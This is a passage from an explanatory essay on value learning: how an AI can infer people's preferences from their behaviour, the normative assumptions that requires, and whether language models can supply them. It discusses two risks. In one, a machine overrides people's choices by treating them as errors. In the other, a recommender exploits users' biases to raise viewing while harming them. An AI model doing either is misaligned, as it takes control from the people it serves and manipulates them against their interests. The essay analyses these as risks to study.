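| Algorithm's estimate | 0.20 |
| Greatest possible error of that estimate | 0.82 |
| Greatest possible error after picking any reward function that fits | 1.64 |

Halving the greatest possible error is useful, but the range includes zero, so we can't tell from the evidence whether the driver preferred right or left. The range could still guide a helper that had to choose, since she would lose at most 0.62 if it steered right but could lose 1.02 if it steered left. The problem had only three unknown values, and for simplicity the algorithm was given exact knowledge of the road and the policies. A real person's reward function would have far more unknowns, so the range could easily be too wide to be useful.

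Lazzati and Metelli show that the reward function with the smallest worst-case error can lie outside the set of candidates that fit the evidence. A machine asked to report Ruth's reward function might therefore limit its error best by reporting one that the evidence rules out.

### Worst case and average case

Suppose that Ruth has a pile of old newspapers in her hall. Her household robot can throw them away, put them in a cupboard or leave them where they are. Three reward functions fit everything she has done so far. The first three rows show how much better or worse each action would be for her than leaving the pile alone:

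| Why the pile is there | Throw away | Put in cupboard | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants a clear hall but keeps putting it off | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| She would like the space but is in no hurry | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| She is keeping the newspapers for good | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Greatest loss | 6 | 4 | 10 |

If the robot picks the action with the best average across the three interpretations, it throws the newspapers away. If it minimises the greatest loss, it puts them in the cupboard, although this is not the best action under any of the interpretations. The loss includes missed benefits as well as harm, so minimising it does not always favour doing nothing. A more cautious robot that considered only the worst outcome would leave the newspapers in the hall, since that is the only action that cannot make Ruth worse off.

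The average depends on how likely each interpretation is, which we cannot learn from Ruth's behaviour if all three fit it equally well. Giving them equal weight is not fully neutral, because the result depends on how we divide them. Suppose we split the third interpretation into two, one on which she is keeping the newspapers as souvenirs and one on which she is keeping them for articles her father wrote, with the same numbers for each. With four equal weights, the averages become 1 for throwing the newspapers away and 1.75 for the cupboard, which changes the robot's choice. Dividing an interpretation has no effect on the greatest loss, but adding a far-fetched one can. If Ruth might be so attached to the pile that moving it at all would be a loss of 20 to her, a robot that minimises the greatest loss should leave it alone, however unlikely this is.

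Changing the scale also matters here. If we double every number in the third row, Ruth's preferences on that interpretation stay the same, so by Davidson's standard nothing has changed. But the cupboard now has the best average. If we multiply the row by 20 instead, leaving the pile alone becomes the action whose greatest loss is smallest. Rescaling is harmless for a helper that uses a single interpretation, but a helper that compares several needs a common scale. Lazzati and Metelli keep every reward at every step between 0 and 1, which is an assumption about how much any one thing can matter to a person.

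The robot could also ask Ruth, as in an assistance game. If the nuisance of being asked counted as a loss of 1 and her answer showed which interpretation was correct, the greatest loss would fall from 4 to 1. But the robot would need to assume that it could interpret her answer.

### What a cautious helper still has to assume

Caution gives no useful guidance if the set of reward functions is unrestricted. The set then contains the opposite of every reward function in it, so the only way to be sure of doing Martin no harm is to do nothing that matters to him under any of them. Minimising the greatest loss is not much better, because the regret bound still applies.

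Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no robust solution. In those cases, the helper must collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee. But observing Martin more would not rule out the flipped interpretation, so the helper still needs normative assumptions even if it accepts several interpretations.

A defender can reply that acting safely requires weaker assumptions than discovering the true reward function. The robot can justify using the cupboard if it knows that one of its three interpretations is right, even if it doesn't know which. Similarly, suppose we rule out that Martin throws his cigarettes away by mistake. He may want to quit and give in to a craving, he may truly enjoy smoking in the evening, or he may change his mind twice a day. People who disagree about which is true could still agree that a helper should put his cigarettes in a box that takes ten minutes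 to open. If he wants to quit, the craving may pass before the box opens, and if he wants to smoke, he has only a short wait.

This reply is convincing about avoiding harm when a mild, reversible action is available, but less so about giving people the help they need. If Martin badly wants to quit, the box may help him much less than hiding the cigarettes would. And if Ella is in danger, waiting until Brown and Jones agree is risky.

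The reply also assumes that the true reward function is in the set. If Ruth keeps the newspapers for a reason nobody thought of, the robot's calculation no longer guarantees that it can lose at most 4. A longer list of interpretations is more likely to include the right one, but it usually leaves the helper fewer safe actions. Ruth's behaviour cannot show where the list should end, because every interpretation on it fits what she does.

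## Which normative assumptions fill the gap, and whose

Even a robot that keeps a list of interpretations needs someone to decide what goes on the list. That decision rests on an assumption about how people think or what they want, and each of the main candidates goes wrong in its own way:

| Assumption | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose nearly optimally | How wants lead to actions | The scale of rewards, potential shaping, and beliefs unless the observer assumes they are accurate | Regular mistakes look like wants, so Martin wants his evening cigarette |
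| People are largely coherent | That the person has beliefs and desires, and is not hopelessly confused | Whether Ruth is forgetful or does not mind rain | The interpreter explains away real contradictions |
| People's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's lights | What their words and beliefs are about | Most of what they want | An understandable false belief looks like an odd desire, such as Karl's wish for shade |
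| People share most human values | That strange readings, such as the flipped pair, are unlikely | Which of several ordinary desires someone has | Unusual people such as Edith, the hermit |
| People have the biases that psychologists have measured | How particular errors distort choices | Unknown biases, and how strong each bias is in one person | The wrong bias can be worse than ignoring behaviour |
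| The mechanism inside the person matters | That some planners describe no process in anyone's head | What each part of the mechanism means | Convenient names for the parts can decide the answer in advance |
| People mean what they say | Which of several readings of their other actions is right | Everything they never talk about | Lies, and honest mistakes about oneself |

An observer can combine several of these assumptions or soften them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends softening near-optimality to *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and thought. It might then be reasonable for Ruth to put up with her forgetfulness rather than check the forecast every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a version that treats biases as good strategies in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it extremely hard to apply,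 and objected that it equates human goals with evolution's.

In daily life, people mostly find out what others want by asking. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) argues that even if behaviour were a good guide to preferences, language would convey them much faster. If Ruth says "I keep forgetting my umbrella", her neighbour immediately learns something he could not have learned from a year of watching her. Lewis included a principle that would entitle the neighbour to believe her: unless a speaker has a special reason for deception or secrecy, what they are disposed to say should normally express what they believe. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires, but he did not quite see how to state it.

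Value learning needs that missing principle. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) points out that people often don't state what they really want. Netflix started by predicting how customers would rate films, then turned to tracking what they watched and whether they stayed, because that evidence was more useful for its business.

### One gap or three

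Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative because those assumptions express beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They also compare their theorem to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with Martin's behaviour as the "is" and his reward function as the "ought". But the gap between what people do and what they want is a gap between two kinds of fact. It can be a plain fact that a burglar wants a painting, and someone can conclude that Martin wants to quit without concluding that he ought to.

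Davidson's norms concern what it takes to have beliefs and desires at all. Lewis explained the status of such norms by dividing the common-sense theory of persons into two parts. The first is a definition, on which something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to principles such as charity. The second is the empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a system. When Lewis wrote that we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe, this "ought" belonged to the definition. It is like the rule that a bishop moves diagonally, which defines what counts as a bishop without implying that anyone should play chess.

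A moral norm is about what is worth wanting, or which wants deserve help. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it has almost no effect on his health. A machine could detect this false belief and correctly predict that he would not smoke if he learned the truth, but it would still need a moral norm to determine whether to help him smoke. De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open, and no further fact about the smoker would settle it, because this is Hume's original gap between is and ought.

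So there are three gaps, although Davidson's and Lewis's norms help to bridge the one between behaviour and wants. An interpreter who uses those norms needs to know what people tend to want, but he doesn't have to judge what they should want or approve of what he finds. A historian who thinks duelling was foolish can still conclude that a man wanted to fight a duel, because she knows what honour meant to men like him.

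Williams would disagree, because his rule selects the interpretation on which a person responds best to reasons, and applying it requires knowing what there is reason to want. But the rule defines what makes an interpretation correct. An observer could still learn what people want from reliable signs, without applying the rule, just as jewellers could recognise gold long before anyone knew its atomic number.

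Martin's craving is a harder case. An observer who knew everything that happens in his brain in the evening might still ask whether he wants the cigarette or whether the craving overpowers what he wants. Both descriptions may fit all the facts, and she could use either to predict his behaviour. The choice matters once she intends to serve his wants, because she then has to decide whether the craving counts as one of them. That decision requires a moral premise, even though the question sounds psychological.

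Gorman and Armstrong use "normative assumption" broadly. Their examples include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that a person's moral values matter more than their tastes, and that a machine should disregard people's unconscious prejudices. The first helps an observer understand people, whereas the other two determine which of their wants the machine should serve, so someone could accept the first and reject the others.

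### Whose standards

Lewis thought an interpreter could only use his own standards, since he would otherwise be using standards he thinks are wrong. This does little harm between neighbours, because Ruth can correct a neighbour who misunderstands her, and he has little power over her. A machine that interprets millions of people by the same standards will make the same mistake in every home. It is also less clear whose standards those are. Gorman and Armstrong note that programmers can build in assumptions without realising it, for example when they correct "obvious errors" or label data with value judgements that nobody around them would question.

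These assumptions can decide what happens to Martin. Suppose that hiding his cigarettes would be worth 10 to him if he wants to quit and −6 if he wants to smoke. A machine that maximises his expected benefit will hide them if it assigns a probability above 6/16, or 37.5 per cent, to his wanting to quit. A developer who believes that people generally do what they want might initially set that probability at 30 per cent, and one who believes that people are weak-willed might set it at 60. If both explanations fit his whole policy, observing him will never change either probability, so the first developer's machine will never hide the cigarettes and the second's always will.

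A charitable developer can also impose too many of his own assumptions. If he cannot imagine wanting twenty years of solitude, his machine may infer that Edith really wants company and keep inviting people to her hut.

A machine that readily interprets people's choices as errors has a reason to take control. Smitha Milli and others had argued that a robot serving someone's preferences should not blindly obey them when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a "darker side" to this argument. If Martin's own choices earn him 6 by his reward function and perfect choices would earn him 10, a machine that maximises his reward gains 4 by choosing for him. It can make a similar gain with anyone who is less than perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Martin may value making his own decisions,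 but the machine will let him do so only if the reward function it has inferred includes that value, or if its developers forbid it to interfere.

Knowledge of people's errors is also useful to someone who does not want to help them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and gets its reward when the user watches to the end. Whether a user does so depends equally on how well the video suits her preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, suit her weaknesses. A score of 0 means that the user would have been just as well off doing something else:

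| What the system knows and does | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and weaknesses, and maximises viewing | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Picks the video that best suits the user's preferences | About 46% | About +3 |

The numbers come from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure it. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine should learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases and then using them to infer values from behaviour. But a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann implies that a machine cannot learn values directly from behaviour, so it would have to rely more on what people say about themselves.

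### How far people agree about what is rational

Developers might avoid imposing their own standards by letting each person judge which of her choices were mistakes. The Allais paradox is a good test of this idea. Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. You first choose between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
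| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D, which Savage's theory forbids. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whether you choose A or B, and the same whether you choose C or D, so they should not affect either choice. Without them, the two choices are identical. When the economist Maurice Allais put problems of this kind to Savage in 1952, Savage's own choices violated his theory, though he later decided he had made a mistake. Allais thought such choices were reasonable because certainty is worth something in itself.

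In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed 29 people an argument against whichever position their choices supported. Some changed their minds, but the most common pattern was still to break Savage's rule. Economists have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Sixty of them broke the rule at first, and 32 of those switched after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched the other way after reading Allais's, so 61 people broke the rule the second time. An observer who asked these people which of their choices were mistakes would have received different answers before and after they read a short text. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore deny that relying on a person's own assessment is a simple solution. They add that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

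Judgements also vary between cultures. The psychologist Joan Miller, who compared American and Indian explanations of behaviour in 1984, attributed the differences to contrasting conceptions of the person and not to thinking ability or experience. *Culture and Cause* reports that American and Chinese students differed in how they perceived the causes of social events, but not of physical ones. In explaining the same crimes, English-language newspapers put more weight on the criminal's character and Chinese-language newspapers on the situation. An interpreter who looks to character might say that Martin is weak-willed, while one who looks to the situation might point out that all his friends smoke after work, and they would help him in different ways. Lillard, in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, reviews further reports of cultural variation and asks whether parts of the European-American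 understanding of minds are universal.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious reply that people understand one another well enough to live together. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity.

Experiments support the reply for simple aims. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people watched an agent act on blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was trying to build. Their judgements correlated at 0.88 with those of a computer model of planning, which would hardly be possible if people judged at random or each in their own way. However, a correlation with a group's judgements can hide disagreements within the group, and building with blocks involves no temptation or conflict. People agree that Martin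 is lighting a cigarette, and mostly agree that he is trying to smoke it. They disagree more about whether to call this a failure, which a helper has to decide.

### Borrowing human judgement from language models

If people share habits of interpretation that nobody can fully write down, a machine might still learn them from what people have written. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* argues that language models can connect descriptions of behaviour with descriptions of goals, and so supply the normative assumptions that the impossibility result shows are needed.

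This does not refute the theorem, because writing is behaviour too. If Martin could say the opposite of what he wants, so could everyone whose words a model learned from. The model can only predict what people would say Martin wants. A developer who treats that prediction as correct makes one normative assumption, that people's shared judgement is right. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out all the assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex, so needing only one is a real gain.

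*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models' judgements match people's. In an earlier experiment, participants had ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. Liu, Geng and colleagues asked language models to compare the same choices in pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead.

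The same models were much worse at predicting what people do. Liu and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a dataset of over 13,000 choices between gambles. The correlation with picking the gamble that pays most on average was 0.48 for people's actual choices and 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions of them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

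Liu and colleagues explain both results by proposing that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are, so a model that has the same bias will interpret choices as people do but mispredict them. They did not ask people to predict the same gambles, but they cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves. If this explanation is right, language models have learned how people interpret each other, including a mistake people make. A developer would then have to choose between a machine that interprets people as other people do and one that predicts their behavior accurately.

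GPT-4o is an old model, but some evidence suggests that better reasoning does not remove the problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models still maximise expected gains by default when they make choices themselves. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tested whether a model could learn a decision maker's preferences from past choices and give suitable advice on new ones. The model did this reliably for some kinds of preference but persistently failed for others.

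If English-language newspapers blame character and Chinese-language ones blame circumstances, how a model interprets Martin's behavior may also depend on how much of each was in its training data. A language model works from descriptions, so before a household robot can use one to interpret Ruth's behavior, something has to turn the camera's pictures into words. "She forgot her umbrella" and "she left her umbrella at home" already contain different interpretations.

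### Inferring values from other values and from reasons

Observers never see how people respond to most of the things they care about. De Font-Reaulx is confident that the French president's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from more basic things that the cousin surely values, such as his health. He proposes that machines do the same, using the formula

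*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *xᵢ*).

Here *V*(*o*) is the total value of an outcome *o* to a person, and *r*(*o*) is its value for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *xᵢ*) is how much *o* changes the expected value of another outcome *xᵢ*, according to the person's own beliefs.

Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccination would reduce her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The vaccination's impact is then 0.06 × 100 = 6. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, being vaccinated has a total value of 5. An observer who sees her get vaccinated and just assigns vaccination a positive reward will miss that she does it to avoid flu. If Miriam learned that she was already immune, the formula would predict that she'd stay at home, but the observer would still expect her to go.

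Values inferred in this way can also reveal mistakes. If a machine has inferred that Ben hates anchovies and he picks up a tin of them, it can infer that he probably thought the tin contained tuna. But someone first has to supply some assumptions about values, such as that people generally do not want to be ill. The formula cannot supply them, because it would hold equally well if every sign were reversed, so that Miriam wanted flu, enjoyed injections and got vaccinated by mistake.

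The reasons people give for their choices can also help. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to derive a *constitution*, a written list of principles for training a language model, from people's ratings of its answers. In one example, a user types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely ask what this means, and a rater prefers the longer one. The rater explained that the shorter answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Without that explanation, one might naturally infer that the rater likes detail.

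Bell and colleagues derived one constitution from ratings alone and another with the help of reasons. In a survey of 51 people, 80 per cent preferred the second. But that constitution also drew on people's general statements about how AI should behave, so the result is weaker evidence for using reasons than it seems. Participants who preferred this constitution often mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which came up much more often in the general statements than in the reasons. Bell and colleagues also accept that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, even when the data include reasons.

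Even an agreed list of principles leaves much undecided. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) discusses a study by Maarten Buyl and others of the comparisons between answers used to train language models. In a large share of cases, the stated principles conflicted or did not favour either answer, so the human or model labellers had to use their own judgement. Labellers sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favoured the same answer. The labels do not record how labellers made these decisions, so a dataset can appear to follow the stated principles even when the labellers' own priorities decided many cases.

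Charity is a principle of this kind. Two developers could both accept that people are largely rational and still disagree about whether Ruth forgot her umbrella or chose to leave it. Razeghi recommends that whoever applies a principle record why they preferred one reading, as judges do, so that others can review the decision. Ruth's robot could then tell her that it assumed she had forgotten the umbrella, and she could explain that she left it because she likes the rain.
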